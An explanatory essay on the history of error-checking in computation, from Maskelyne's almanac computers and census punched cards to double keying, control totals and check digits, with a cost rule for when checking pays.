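# How checking habits in computing declined as machines became reliable, and what this predicts for AI

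## What checking is and when it pays

Checking a computed result means testing whether it is right before relying on it. People who did large amounts of computation used to put much of their effort into this. They did sums twice and added control figures, and later they built spare digits into data and spare circuits into machines. As machines became more reliable, people dropped many of these checks, applied others only to samples, and moved others inside the machine. People brought some back after failures. Users of artificial intelligence now face the same decision about how much of a machine's output to check. Whether this history is a guide for them depends on why people gave up the older checks.

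Balancing a checkbook is a household example. The account holder wrote every payment and deposit in a small paper register, kept a running balance, and compared it with the bank's statement. After allowing for uncashed checks, any difference meant that one side had made a mistake. By December 2012, only 46% of Americans with a checking account still balanced it with a paper register, while 39% reconciled it through an online program and 7% did not regularly monitor it at all, according to a poll of 2,132 adults for the National Endowment for Financial Education, a US nonprofit (*Checkbook Balancing 2012 Survey Summary*, 2012). People were describing their own habits, so the poll may overstate how many checked. Paper checks themselves have since become rarer, falling from 19% of the bills that US consumers paid in 2020 to 7% in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed (2025), one of the regional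 banks of the US central bank.

People still look at their accounts. Munis (2026), in *Most Americans would rather ditch social media than their beloved banking apps*, reports a Wells Fargo survey in which only 16% of American adults were willing to give up banking apps for a year. But the balance in the app comes from the bank. Someone who opens the app ten times a day may well spot a strange payment, but without a register they have no second total to compare with that balance.

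### Three kinds of error

A worker earns $20 an hour, and time and a half beyond 40 hours. The correct pay for a 45-hour week is 40 × $20 plus 5 × $30, or $950. This calculation can go wrong in three different ways.

A *mechanical error* occurs when an operation isn't carried out as specified. For example, a clerk types 54 hours instead of 45, so the worker receives $1,220. A flipped bit in the computer's memory could have the same effect.

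A *design fault* is a mistake in the specified procedure, so it repeats whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose a programmer mistakenly sets the overtime threshold at 48 hours. The machine then follows its instructions perfectly and, every week, pays $900 to everyone who worked 45 hours.

A *semantic error* is an output that is well formed but false or unfit for its purpose. Suppose the worker took Friday off without pay and worked only 36 hours, but the supervisor copied the planned 45 from the rota. The worker's pay comes out as $950 instead of the $720 earned, even though the typing is accurate, the overtime rule is right, and $950 is an ordinary week's pay.

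Having a second clerk type in the hours again would reveal the mistyped 54, but not the wrong threshold. It would also miss the false hours on the rota, because both clerks would copy them from the same sheet. To find the wrong threshold, someone has to work out a payslip by hand from the employment contract, and to find the false hours, they have to check the door log or ask who was in on Friday.

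### A second source, with errors of its own

Every check needs a second source of information about the right answer, such as another person's calculation, a record someone else kept, or a property that any right answer must have. The second source's errors must also be independent of the first's, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in the other more likely.

Having two people do the same work catches more errors when their mistakes are independent. If two clerks each get one item in 100 wrong, independently, both will be wrong on the same item once in 10,000, and even then their wrong answers will usually differ. Suppose instead that whenever the first clerk errs, the second has a 30% chance of making the identical mistake, perhaps because the handwriting on the sheet is bad. The clerks will then agree on a wrong answer for three items in 1,000, at least thirty times as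 many as before. When errors are *correlated*, meaning that they tend to occur together, agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

Makers of mathematical tables knew this problem well. The science writer Dionysius Lardner collected cases of it in *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article about Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine. Tables of logarithms from Paris, Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence all contained the same six errors, as did a set in Chinese characters that belonged to the Royal Society. The publishers had copied from one another, in a line going back to a Dutch table of 1628, so comparing the Berlin table with the Florence one would not have revealed any of the six errors.

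Copying leaves evidence, but people working separately can also make the same mistake, which is harder to detect. Two people independently computed the position of the star χ Cephei for the Astronomical Society's star catalogue and agreed in every figure. A third examined the catalogue carefully and found no error. Francis Baily suspected one, recomputed the position and got the same number. He noticed only by accident, while going over his working a second time, that he had made the same mistake as the first two. Lardner still thought that having separate people do the computation was the most effective check, and that it was better if they used different methods, which makes them less likely to go wrong at the same step.

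These anecdotes don't give a rate, but John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured one for software. They tested N-version programming, a method dating from 1978 in which several teams write the same program separately and the machines vote on the answer. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version had to pass 200 test inputs before the experimenters ran it on a million more. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that the programs were individually very reliable but failed together on substantially more inputs than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers were students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional teams. The experiment does show that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee they will fail independently. For life-critical systems,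 Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at the very low failure rates required. Cost kept the method rare outside safety-critical work. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people are trying the method again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

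### The cost rule

A sound check may still not be worth making. Let p be the error rate, d the chance that the check catches an error, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of checking one item. Without the check, the expected loss per item is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but every item now costs c. So the check pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check catches nine errors in ten, an error costs $50, and a check costs $0.20, or half a minute of a clerk's time at $24 an hour.

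| Error rate (p) | Loss (L) | Expected saving per item (p × d × L) | Cost (c) | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 | $0.45 | $0.20 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $0.045 | $0.20 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $4.50 | $0.20 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $0.045 | $0.20 | No |

The break-even error rate is one in 225 when $50 is at stake and one in 22,500 when $5,000 is. Someone who stops checking because the machine has improved may therefore be acting sensibly, provided the stakes are the same as before.

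The formula has a single d, but a real check has a different d for each kind of error. Typing the hours twice might catch 90% of typing errors and none of the false timesheets. Once better keyboards or scanners have made typing errors rare enough, it makes sense to stop typing the hours twice. But the timesheets may be as unreliable as ever, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the results no longer need checking.

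Design faults also change the calculation, because they repeat. The wrong overtime threshold costs each worker on a 45-hour week $50. If there are 1,000 such workers, checking one payslip by hand could save them a total of $50,000 a week, and checking the other 999 would save almost nothing more.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories met the same problem with incoming parts. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on industrial quality control, gave a rule for it in *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule, using k1 for the cost of inspecting one part and k2 for the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The factory should inspect every part if the fraction of defective parts is above k1/k2, and none if it is below. This is the cost rule with c = k1, L = k2 and a perfect inspector (d = 1).

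Checking only some items is never cheaper than the better of checking all or none. A factory that inspects half its parts pays half the full inspection bill and half the full repair bill, so its total is midway between the cost of inspecting everything and the cost of inspecting nothing. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing would break even if one circuit in 100 were defective. The actual rate was 15 in 100,000, yet the company tested every circuit and wasted nearly $18 on each 60-circuit set. In a department store, by contrast, a check cost $0.25, a mistake that surfaced later cost $500, and one transaction in 1,000 was wrong. Checking would break even at one in 2,000, so the store should have checked every transaction.

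The rule covers one type of part at a time and applies only under certain conditions. The factory must test the finished product before it leaves, a bad part must always make the product fail that test, a good part must never do so, and replacements must be available. The defect rate must also be stable, which the factory can know only if it keeps charting the rate. In 1985 Papadakis, who supervised a group working on quality systems and inspection, compared the rule with several manufacturing cases. It matched good practice in all of them, but in some the process never became stable enough for full inspection to end. The proof also assumes that each part's condition is unrelated to the next one's. When one bad item suggests that its neighbours are bad too, as with the overtime threshold, inspecting a few can be the best policy.

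Office work tends not to meet the conditions about the final test. A television with a dead circuit fails on the bench, but a payslip for the wrong amount looks like any other and may never come back for correction, so k2 is hard even to estimate. The manufacturing consultant Michel Baudin makes a similar complaint about factories in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017). He finds the formula logically sound, but says the cost of accepting a defective item is mostly damage to reputation, which is hard to quantify.

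Deming called dependence on inspection "hazardous and costly" and preferred to improve the process, though he allowed for full inspection in extreme cases such as threats to safety, according to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*. Yet he also listed a bank's calculations and paperwork among the activities where mistakes are "inevitable but intolerable". A quarter of a century later, Baudin (2012) found this odd. Someone who pays a utility bill online expects the exact amount to be transferred without human involvement, whereas someone who occasionally sends $300,000 from Russia to the United States can expect a human to look at the transfer. The banks' arithmetic is presumably just as good for both payments, but the second has far more at stake and there are more reasons it might be a payment that nobody should make.

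### Three meanings of decline

When people say a check has declined, they may mean that someone removed it, limited it to a sample, or automated it, and these changes have different consequences.

Removal is what happened to many checkbook registers. Nobody does the comparison any more, and whatever errors it used to catch now go through.

Thinning means examining a random part of the work and inferring the quality of the rest, as the US Census Bureau did with some of its card punching in 1940. Western Electric, the American telephone manufacturer, said in its quality handbook that sampling was usually more economical than inspecting every unit. Sampling looks like a poor choice under Deming's rule, which favors checking either everything or nothing, but a sample can also show how much checking is needed. For example, under the US military's sampling standard, an inspector could switch to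 much smaller samples after ten accepted lots in a row with few enough defective units in total, if production was continuous. One lot with too many defective units brought the normal samples back.

When machines do the checking, people see less of it, though there may be more of it than before, because a check that takes almost no effort is worth running even when errors are very rare. Automation also changes which errors a check can catch. The documentation for CSPro, a software package for processing censuses and surveys, gives an example. If a clerk enters a birthplace code that does not exist, the computer's edit should catch it. If the clerk swaps two digits and produces the code of another real place, the computer accepts it and the false birthplace goes into the tables. The documentation therefore recommends that people verify a sample of each coder's work.

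Samples also matter because applying the cost rule requires a value for p, and checking is the main way to get one. Suppose an office handles 100,000 items a year and drops its $0.20 check when the error rate reaches one in 1,000. Errors then cost it $5,000 a year. If the rate later climbs back to one in 100, they cost $50,000, and the full check would be worth its $20,000 again, but the office would have no record of the change. Checking one item in 50 would cost $400 a year, and the number of errors found would rise from two to about 18. SPC for Excel adds the same caution to Deming's rule, saying that "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that the process is stable.

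Even this gets difficult at very low error rates. Baudin gives the example of a supplier that delivers 1,000 parts a day, with three defective parts per million. An uninspected delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects, and inspecting 260 of its parts raises that only to 99.7%. A spotless record doesn't establish the error rate either. Dividing past failures by past deliveries gives a rate of zero after one clean delivery, which is absurd. Baudin instead uses Laplace's rule of succession, which initially assumes that every defect rate is equally likely. After n clean deliveries in a row, the rule gives the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of being clean. That is two-thirds after one delivery and 99.9% after 1,000, provided the supplier keeps working in the same way.

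An office that no longer checks will still hear about some errors through complaints, but these are a poor substitute for a measured p because they come from people who have noticed an error and want it corrected. The worker who received $900 instead of $950 may well write in, while the one who was overpaid, at $1,220, has less reason to.

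## Checking human calculation, 1767 to 1940

Until well into the twentieth century, a computer was a person. Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, employed 35 of them between 1767 and 1811 to produce the *Nautical Almanac*, which let sailors find their longitude from the Moon. At any given moment, the angle between the Moon and a particular star is the same from anywhere on Earth. A navigator could therefore measure the angle, look up the Greenwich time the almanac listed for it, and work out the longitude from the difference between Greenwich time and the ship's local time. The almanac cut the calculation from over four hours to 30 minutes.

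The historian Mary Croarken describes Maskelyne's system in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2007). A single entry could require 12 look-ups in other tables and 14 arithmetical operations, most of them on eight-figure numbers in base 60. One wrong digit could put a ship's calculated position off by 60 miles, which might be fatal near land in poor visibility. L in the cost rule was therefore very large for every entry.

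### Two computers and a comparer

Between four and nine people worked on the almanac at any one time. Most had other jobs, as clergymen, schoolmasters or surveyors, and did the calculations at home for piece rates. Maskelyne sent each of them books, tables and a list of "computing rules", which he insisted they follow.

Maskelyne gave each month of the almanac to two computers. One calculated the Moon's latitude and longitude at noon each day, and the other, called the anti-computer, did the same for midnight. They posted their tables to him, and he passed them to a third person, the comparer. The comparer merged the two sets into a single series at 12-hour intervals and checked whether the positions changed smoothly. Once satisfied, the comparer sent the positions back, and the computers worked out the Moon's position for every three hours and then its distances from the stars.

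The comparer also checked the two computers' work against each other, wrote to them with corrections where they disagreed, and recalculated some typical values in case both had made the same systematic error. As a last check, Maskelyne compared the almanac every year with its French counterpart, the *Connaissance des Temps*, and published a list of errata, which was usually shorter than the French one.

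In 1770 the comparer Malachy Hitchins, a vicar in Cornwall, noticed that the tables from two computers, Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins, agreed too closely to have been calculated independently. The two men had been copying from each other. A month has about 240 three-hourly values. If each man had independently got one value in 100 wrong, they would have disagreed about five times a month, and the chance of a month with no disagreement would have been less than 1%.

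Maskelyne dismissed both men and demanded that they pay for the extra work they had caused the comparer. They both lived in London and went to the same coffee house, so from then on he tried to pair computers who lived far apart. Distance made copying harder, but the computers followed the same rules and used the same tables, so their errors still weren't fully independent.

### How differencing exposes an error

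The comparer tested a table for smoothness by *differencing*, which meant subtracting each entry from the next, then subtracting each of these differences from the next, and so on. In a table of squares, the second differences are always 2. If someone swapped two digits of 25² and wrote 652 instead of 625, the second differences around that entry would no longer be 2.

| Number | Square as written | Difference from this square to the next | Change from the previous difference |
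|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 441 | 43 | |
| 22 | 484 | 45 | 2 |
| 23 | 529 | 47 | 2 |
| 24 | 576 | 76 | 29 |
| 25 | **652** | 24 | −52 |
| 26 | 676 | 53 | 29 |
| 27 | 729 | 55 | 2 |
| 28 | 784 | 57 | 2 |
| 29 | 841 | | |

Three numbers in the last column are wrong, by +27, −54 and +27. An error of e in one entry changes three second differences by e, −2e and e, with the largest change in the row of the bad entry. The checker can therefore tell which square is wrong and that it is 27 too large.

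The Moon moves smoothly enough over a few days that repeated differencing of correct positions leaves only small numbers. Maskelyne's comparer took differences six times. A single error of size e changes seven of the sixth differences, by e, −6e, 15e, −20e, 15e, −6e and e, so an error of 50 units in the last place changes the middle one by 1,000.

Giving the noon and midnight positions to different computers made this check more powerful. Suppose the noon computer used a wrong constant that made every longitude too large by the same amount, e. Differencing the noon values alone would not reveal the error, because it would cancel in the first subtraction. But with correct midnight values in between, the series would zigzag, and the error would grow to 32e in the sixth differences. The split also saved work, since nobody had to calculate the same position twice. If both computers used the same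 wrong constant, however, the merged series would be smooth but wrong throughout. The comparer's recalculated values could reveal that error, provided the comparer didn't use the same constant.

Croarken remarks that repeating a calculation and comparing the results is not the most efficient or effective way to find errors. It doubles the work, and when the two results differ, it doesn't show which is wrong. People who follow the same steps can also err at the same step, as the computers of χ Cephei did. Differencing takes only a few subtractions per entry, and letters between Maskelyne's computers show that they used it on their own work too. The almanac had an enviable reputation for accuracy in Maskelyne's lifetime, but that reputation and its short list of errata are weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

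### Calculating machines made checking cheaper

Differencing was still a standard check when Donald Sadler joined the Nautical Almanac Office in 1930. Sadler (2008) recalls in *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* that one of his first jobs was to fill in the Moon's position for every hour between values already calculated for midnight and noon. He did this by adding up small differences, and the total had to match the next known value exactly. The check was essential but not sufficient, because two mistakes in addition could cancel out.

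In 1933 the office began using National accounting machines, which were built for business. L. J. Comrie, its superintendent, had spent years looking for a commercial machine that could take differences mechanically, and the National could take them up to the fifth difference. The office later bought a version that worked in degrees, minutes and seconds, which existed only because businesses needed to do sums in pence. According to Sadler, the machines transformed both calculation and checking. They lowered c, the effort a check takes, so more checks were worth making. Comrie also often used the National to check mathematical tables, and found several thousand errors in one set by a Japanese author, Hayashi.

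He would accept an error of one, or possibly two, in the last figure of the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Differencing could hardly have enforced a stricter limit, because rounding alone can disturb a sixth difference by up to 32 units, while an error of one unit disturbs it by at most 20.

The office also tried having calculations repeated independently. To produce the Moon's position, the staff added up many contributions that different people had calculated at different times, and Sadler thought this step especially prone to error. Comrie therefore asked A. C. D. Crommelin, a retired astronomer, to calculate the position separately for dates 100 days apart, which took an experienced computer about six hours per date. Very few of Crommelin's results agreed with the office's, and Sadler had to find out why.

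Crommelin had misread instructions, looked up values wrongly and made many mistakes in arithmetic. Even his agreements with the office were accidental. After much work, Sadler concluded that the office's figures had been right, apart from a few minor queries. Crommelin's errors were independent enough of the office's, but he made so many more that a disagreement was mostly evidence against him.

Proofreading had a different weakness, which was that the errors left after one reading are the ones readers tend to miss. Sadler remembered Comrie having one published table read three times. The first reading found, say, 300 errors, the second 20 more and the third another 5. If every reader had the same chance of catching any error, the first two figures would imply that each reading caught about 93% of the errors present, and the third would have found only one or two. Sadler was giving rough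 numbers from memory, but they fit the pattern. The d in the cost rule therefore falls each time the same check is repeated.

People also disagreed about when to stop checking. Comrie fell out with L. M. Milne-Thomson, his co-author on a book of four-figure tables, largely because Comrie spent a great deal of time looking for the last few errors and Milne-Thomson thought this unnecessary. Sadler guessed that Milne-Thomson believed a few undetected errors mattered little. But an error in a printed table is like a design fault, because it misleads everyone who looks up that entry for as long as the book is in use.

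### Punched cards at the US census

The US census required much simpler work in far larger quantities. Clerks copied answers from handwritten forms onto cards by punching holes, and electrical tabulators counted the holes. Herman Hollerith, who invented the system, wrote in a patent application that it might be desirable to verify the copying "entirely or in part".

By 1910 tabulators were doing some of the checking, according to Columbia University's *Hollerith Pantographic Card Punch*. A bell rang whenever a card registered properly, and the operator listened for it. If a clerk had forgotten to punch a person's race, for example, the card didn't register and the bell didn't ring. The operator then set the card aside for someone to supply the missing item.

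Before the final count, the Census Bureau also ran cards through a special machine in what it called a verification run. The machine rejected cards that were incomplete or had inconsistent items. The fault could be in the punching or in the original form, so the check could catch some semantic errors as well as mechanical ones. Leon Truesdell, a historian quoted on a Columbia University page, dates the run to 1900, but the same page credits such runs to a wiring panel that Hollerith invented in 1906.

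The machine also rejected many cards just for containing something rare. Suppose a million cards include 50 for people who really have an unusual occupation, and punching errors have added 100 more. Two-thirds of the cards for that occupation would be wrong, whereas the same 100 errors would hardly affect the count for an occupation with 100,000 members. Checking the rare items first therefore finds more of the harmful errors for the same effort.

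### Sampling the punchers' work in 1940

For the 1940 census, the Bureau employed 2,400 punchers and used 1,859 punching machines, according to the National Archives' *Card Punch Operators working on population cards*. It also began to check some of the punching by sample, according to *Innovations in the Decennial Census of Population and Housing*, a history that a former Bureau staff member wrote for the National Research Council. W. Edwards Deming, whose all-or-none rule for factories came decades later, worked at the Bureau at the time. *On sample inspection in the processing of census returns*, by Deming and Geoffrey, describes using sampling inspection for this kind of clerical work.

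An example shows why sampling appealed to an office with so many cards. Suppose an inspector takes 100 cards at random from each batch of 2,000, and checks the whole batch if two or more of the 100 are wrong. A puncher who gets one card in 1,000 wrong would trigger a full check less than once in 200 batches, while one who gets one in 20 wrong would trigger it 96% of the time. The inspector would avoid nearly 95% of the work of checking the careful puncher's cards, but would let through about two wrong cards per batch.

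A census can usually tolerate the errors that sample checking misses. One randomly mispunched card changes a count of thousands or millions by one, whereas a single wrong entry in the *Nautical Almanac* could endanger a ship. Random errors also partly cancel in a total, though errors that all go in the same direction don't. *Sampling in a Governmental Statistical System* (Deming, 1952) lists several purposes of such sampling, including improving quality, saving time and money, and finding out how clerical errors affected the published tables.

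He accepted a sample only if every item had a known chance of selection, which in practice meant choosing with random numbers. A convenient portion of a card file didn't qualify, because nobody can calculate how far the rest of the file might differ from it.

Even a perfect check of the punching only establishes that the card matches the form. In 1940 many forms had incomplete or contradictory answers about employment. Clerks coded these answers inconsistently and still left two million people without an employment status. For 1950, according to *Innovations in the Decennial Census of Population and Housing*, the Bureau gave this work to a sorting machine wired to assign a code to each of thousands of combinations of answers, using a best guess where necessary. The machine treated identical answers identically, so a bad guess in the wiring would have been a design fault affecting every card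 with those answers.

The census missed some people entirely. To measure this, the Census Bureau had its enumerators in 1940 fill out a special card for every baby born in the previous four months, and later compared about 700,000 of these cards with birth records. The birth records were also incomplete, but they were collected separately, so the comparison could reveal gaps in both the census and the records.

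After the 1950 census, the Bureau tried repetition instead, sending people back to a sample of areas and households to look for anyone the census had missed. This survey implied a net undercount of 2.1 million. Studies based on population statistics put it at perhaps 5 to 5.5 million. The survey's estimate was lower because the survey missed many of the same people as the census.

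## Double keying, check digits and control totals, 1940s to today

A few mispunched cards hardly change a census count, so the Census Bureau could check some of its punching by sample in 1940. A company that paid its staff from punched cards could tolerate fewer errors, because each wrong card could mean a wrong paycheck. Van Ness (1962) calculated in *Principles of Punched Card Data Processing* that an operator who punched 10,000 columns an hour had 80,000 chances a day to make a mistake. Even at one error per 10,000 columns, eight errors a day would enter the company's records, and Van Ness thought most operators did much worse.

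The standard remedy was *key verification*, or double keying. A second operator typed the same data again, and a machine flagged any difference.

### The second operator

IBM's machine for this was the 056 verifier, which dates from 1949 according to the IT History Society's *IBM 056 Card Verifier*. It looked like a card punch, but it read holes instead of making them. The second operator fed in the finished cards and retyped everything from the original documents. The machine compared each keystroke with the hole in that column and moved to the next column if they matched. Otherwise it stopped and a red light came on.

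The second operator then checked the document again and retyped the character, in case she had made the mistake. If the mismatch remained, the machine cut a notch above the column and the card went back to a punch operator, who made a new one that also had to go through the verifier. A card without errors got a notch in its right edge, and Van Ness wanted no card to leave the punching section without that notch.

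Key verification nearly doubled the time it took to get data onto cards, so not everyone used it. Banks and the military had verifiers, but Columbia University apparently had none, according to Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 026 Key Punch*. A student who made a typing mistake lost little more than a few points on the homework.

An error could get through only if both operators made it. Van Ness thought this was unlikely and that bad handwriting would be the most likely cause. If someone wrote a 5 that looked like a 3, both operators might type a 3.

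### Following a total through a payroll

Key verification checked only the typing. The cards then went through sorters, calculators and tabulators, where an operator could lose a card or skip a step. *Control totals* helped catch these later errors. A control total is a sum taken before processing that must match the sum taken afterwards.

Van Ness follows some control totals through a payroll. The timekeeping department added up the week's hours on an adding machine and sent the paper tape along with the employees' clock cards. After the punch operators had finished, a tabulator added up the hours on the punched cards. Suppose five clock cards show 40, 45, 38, 40 and 36 hours, so the total on the tape is 199. If a punch operator typed 54 instead of 45, the tabulator would print 208. If the 38-hour card went missing, the tabulator would print 161.

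When the totals agreed, the operator entered them on a control sheet, and later reports had to match them. Gross pay was newly calculated and had no earlier total to match, so the operator checked it by running the cards through the calculator again with a different control panel, a removable board whose wiring determined what the machine did. Next, total gross pay minus total taxes and deductions had to equal total net pay. Finally, someone added up the amounts printed on the paychecks and compared the sum with the net pay on the control sheet.

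Even so, a total can be right when the items in it are wrong. One of Van Ness's control sheets covered the hourly rates of 1,074 employees, which added up to $3,112.612. Two new employees raised the total by $4.000. If one earned $2.50 and the other $1.50, an operator could have swapped their rates without changing the total. The payroll department therefore also compared every change with the original document by eye.

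Some control totals had no meaning except as a check. In a file of parts, an operator might add 20 screws, 100 feet of wire and 50 gallons of paint to get a *hash total* of 170. If that total changed when nobody had altered the file, an error had occurred.

The adding-machine tape was in effect a second typing of the most important numbers by someone in another department, so its errors were fairly independent of the punch operator's. But it had a lot of errors. According to Van Ness, the biggest problem in matching totals was that the totals sent with the documents were inaccurate. He also conceded that an inventory job would go faster without its controls and that the results would probably still be right most of the time, but he didn't think that was good enough.

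### A digit computed from the others

A *check digit* puts the second source of information inside the number itself. In 1954 Hans Peter Luhn, an engineer at IBM, applied for a patent on a hand-held device that computed check digits. In *Computer for verifying numbers*, Luhn (1960) had in mind part numbers, which people copied repeatedly as they ordered, made, invoiced and shipped the part. A check digit can test every one of those copies, whereas double keying tests only one.

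Luhn's method doubles every other digit of a number, starting with the last. If doubling gives a two-digit number, its digits are added together, so 8 becomes 16 and then 7. For 4093, the 3 becomes 6, the 0 stays 0, and the 9 and 4 are left undoubled, which gives a sum of 19. The check digit brings the sum to a multiple of ten, so here it is 1 and the full number is 40931.

| Number typed | Sum | Result |
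|---|---|---|
| 40931 (correct) | 4 + 0 + 9 + 6 + 1 = 20 | Accepted |
| 409**8**1 (8 instead of 3) | 4 + 0 + 9 + 7 + 1 = 21 | Rejected |
| 40**39**1 (9 and 3 swapped) | 4 + 0 + 3 + 9 + 1 = 17 | Rejected |
| 4**90**31 (0 and 9 swapped) | 4 + 9 + 0 + 6 + 1 = 20 | Accepted |

The University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm* lists what each digit adds to the sum, with and without doubling. No two digits add the same amount in the same position, so the check catches any single wrong digit. The list also shows why the check misses one swap of neighboring digits. Doubling changes the contributions of the digits 0 to 4 by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those of 5 to 9 by −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. Swapping two neighbors moves the doubling from one to the other, and the sum stays a multiple of ten only if doubling changes both contributions by the same amount. The only two different digits for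 which it does are 0 and 9.

How much this helps depends on which mistakes people make. The Dutch mathematician Verhoeff (1969) obtained samples of real errors from two Dutch clearing houses, which handled payments between accounts. His largest group contained 12,112 cases in which someone had turned one six-digit number into another.

| Kind of error | Cases | Share | Would Luhn's digit catch it? |
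|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | 9,574 | 79.0% | Always |
| Two neighboring digits swapped | 1,237 | 10.2% | Unless they are 0 and 9 |
| Other errors in two digits | 633 | 5.2% | Usually |
| Three or more wrong digits | 668 | 5.5% | About nine times in ten, if the result is random |

The table leaves out missing and extra digits, which were also common. Of the 22,733 errors in the whole sample, 5,342 changed the length of the number.

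Verhoeff also counted which digits people confused. The most common substitution was a 3 for a 5, with 431 cases, the same misreading Van Ness feared both operators might make. Double keying is weakest against this error, but Luhn's check digit always catches it. Verhoeff then devised a check digit that also catches every swap of neighboring digits, including 09 and 90. Others later published mistaken proofs that no such decimal code could exist.

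No check digit could catch the errors that Verhoeff called "semantic", such as correctly copying the wrong person's account number. He thought these errors might determine how much checking was worthwhile. If a system had 100 errors a day and 50 were semantic, one check digit might cut the undetected errors to 55, and a second, at double the cost, only to 50.5. He had no figure for how common semantic errors were in practice.

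Luhn's check digit is still in use. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a website that rejects a mistyped card number has probably run Luhn's check without contacting the card company.

### Why double keying shrank

Double keying depended on cheap labor. Van Ness reports that average hourly earnings in the US rose from $0.63 in 1939 to $2.35 in 1960, faster than the rent on office machines did. He wrote that companies had once been able to check and double-check cheaply, but that this was becoming less practical.

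IBM's *Data Entry Marketing Guide*, a confidential sales handbook from the later 1960s, compares the cost of punching and verifying cards with that of using display terminals connected to a computer. Its example is a company that processed 70,000 invoices a week with 17 card punches, 12 verifiers and 29 operators. The costs appear to be monthly.

| | Punches and verifiers | Display terminals |
|---|---|---|
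| Operators | 29 | 22 |
| Wages | $13,050 | $9,900 |
| Equipment | $1,532 | $4,423 |
| Programming, cards and other costs | $731 | $486 |
| **Total** | **$15,313** | **$14,809** |

The 12 verifier operators and their machines accounted for about 40% of the original cost. The new system kept only one verifier, for the small amount of work still on cards. Programmed checks replaced most of the verifiers' work on invoices. Check digits covered customer codes and invoice numbers. For the rest, the computer multiplied the quantity by the unit price and compared the result with the invoice total. If an operator typed 21 instead of 12 for items at $3.50 each, the computer would get $73.50, which didn't match the total of $42.00.

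According to IBM's sales material, the terminals saved only $504, or about 3%, and IBM would have collected nearly three times as much for equipment. IBM also assumed that the terminals would let operators do 40% more work, partly because they no longer had to feed cards or type leading zeros, so dropping the second typing did not account for the loss of all seven operators. IBM's figures included cheaper options. A machine that recorded typing on magnetic tape brought the total to $14,675, and an optical reader for handwritten numbers brought it to $10,544, if the company could get its staff to write clearly.

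Double keying declined because a computer could do much of the same checking for less money, and each error the computer caught left fewer for a second operator to find. At IBM's prices, a verifier and its operator cost about $3 an hour, or 1.5 cents a card if she checked 200 cards an hour. If one card in 100 was wrong, double keying would save money if an error cost more than about $1.50. If programmed checks already caught nine errors in ten, only one card in 1,000 would still be wrong, and an error would have to cost more than about $15, even with operators no more accurate than before.

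IBM also told its salesmen that operators noticed about five in six of their own typing errors. It gave no data for this, but said the proportion was fairly constant even though error rates varied widely between customers. IBM described double keying as the most complete check, but recommended proofreading where mistakes mattered little and the data was mostly words. Some customers had found proofreading faster and much cheaper.

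### Wrong but valid

The computer's check could catch some errors that a second operator would miss. If the salesman had multiplied 12 by $3.50 and written $45.00, both operators would have copied the $45.00, but the computer would have detected the error.

Other errors became harder to catch. Suppose the order form says size 8 for a shirt and the operator types 6. A second operator would probably have typed 8, and the red light would have come on. A program can check that size 6 exists and that the price is right for a shirt, but it can't check the size against anything else on the order. The same is true of colors, delivery dates and many other items. Multiplying the quantity by the price also won't reveal that the two were swapped, because 12 × 3 equals 3 × 12.

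Neither method could catch the mistake if the customer had asked for the wrong size. The Welsh exam board WJEC still teaches students about double entry and automatic checks, and warns that errors can get past both.

### Double entry in clinical trials

Medical researchers kept using double keying after punched cards fell out of use, under the name *double data entry*. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) describes it as the gold standard for getting paper forms into a computer, but laborious.

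An experiment suggests that proofreading, the cheaper alternative to double keying, may catch few errors. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to type 30 sheets of data once, type them twice, or type them once and check them by eye. Those who checked by eye made about 30 times as many errors as those who typed twice, and did not do significantly better than those who typed only once. Because of their errors, two-thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items go together. Some values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Professional proofreaders might do better than these newly trained students.

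The second typing had a much smaller benefit in records from actual studies. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008.

| Method | Errors per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|
| Double entry | 14 |
| Single entry | 29 |
| Optical scanning | 74 |
| Copying data out of medical records | 657 |

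Few of these papers were controlled experiments, and they counted errors in different ways. Some of the single-entry systems also had programmed checks, which would have narrowed the gap, so the twofold difference is only a rough measure of what double entry achieves. But the error rate in the last row is so much higher than the others that these problems are unlikely to explain the difference. A second typing prevented about 15 errors per 10,000 fields, while people who read through medical records and picked out the data made more than 40 times that many.

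Typing error rates also vary greatly from place to place. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (2018) gives the results of double entry at four sites, each with more than a million entries. At Gambissara, 212 entries were wrong, or about one in 6,800. At Dioro, 22,479 were wrong, or one in 47. Under the cost rule, Gambissara could reasonably have stopped double entry while Dioro kept it, but nobody could have known this without checking both. The study reports a final error rate of 0% at every site, which means only that no known differences between the two entries remained. An error that both typists made, such as misreading the same 5 as a 3, would have gone undetected.

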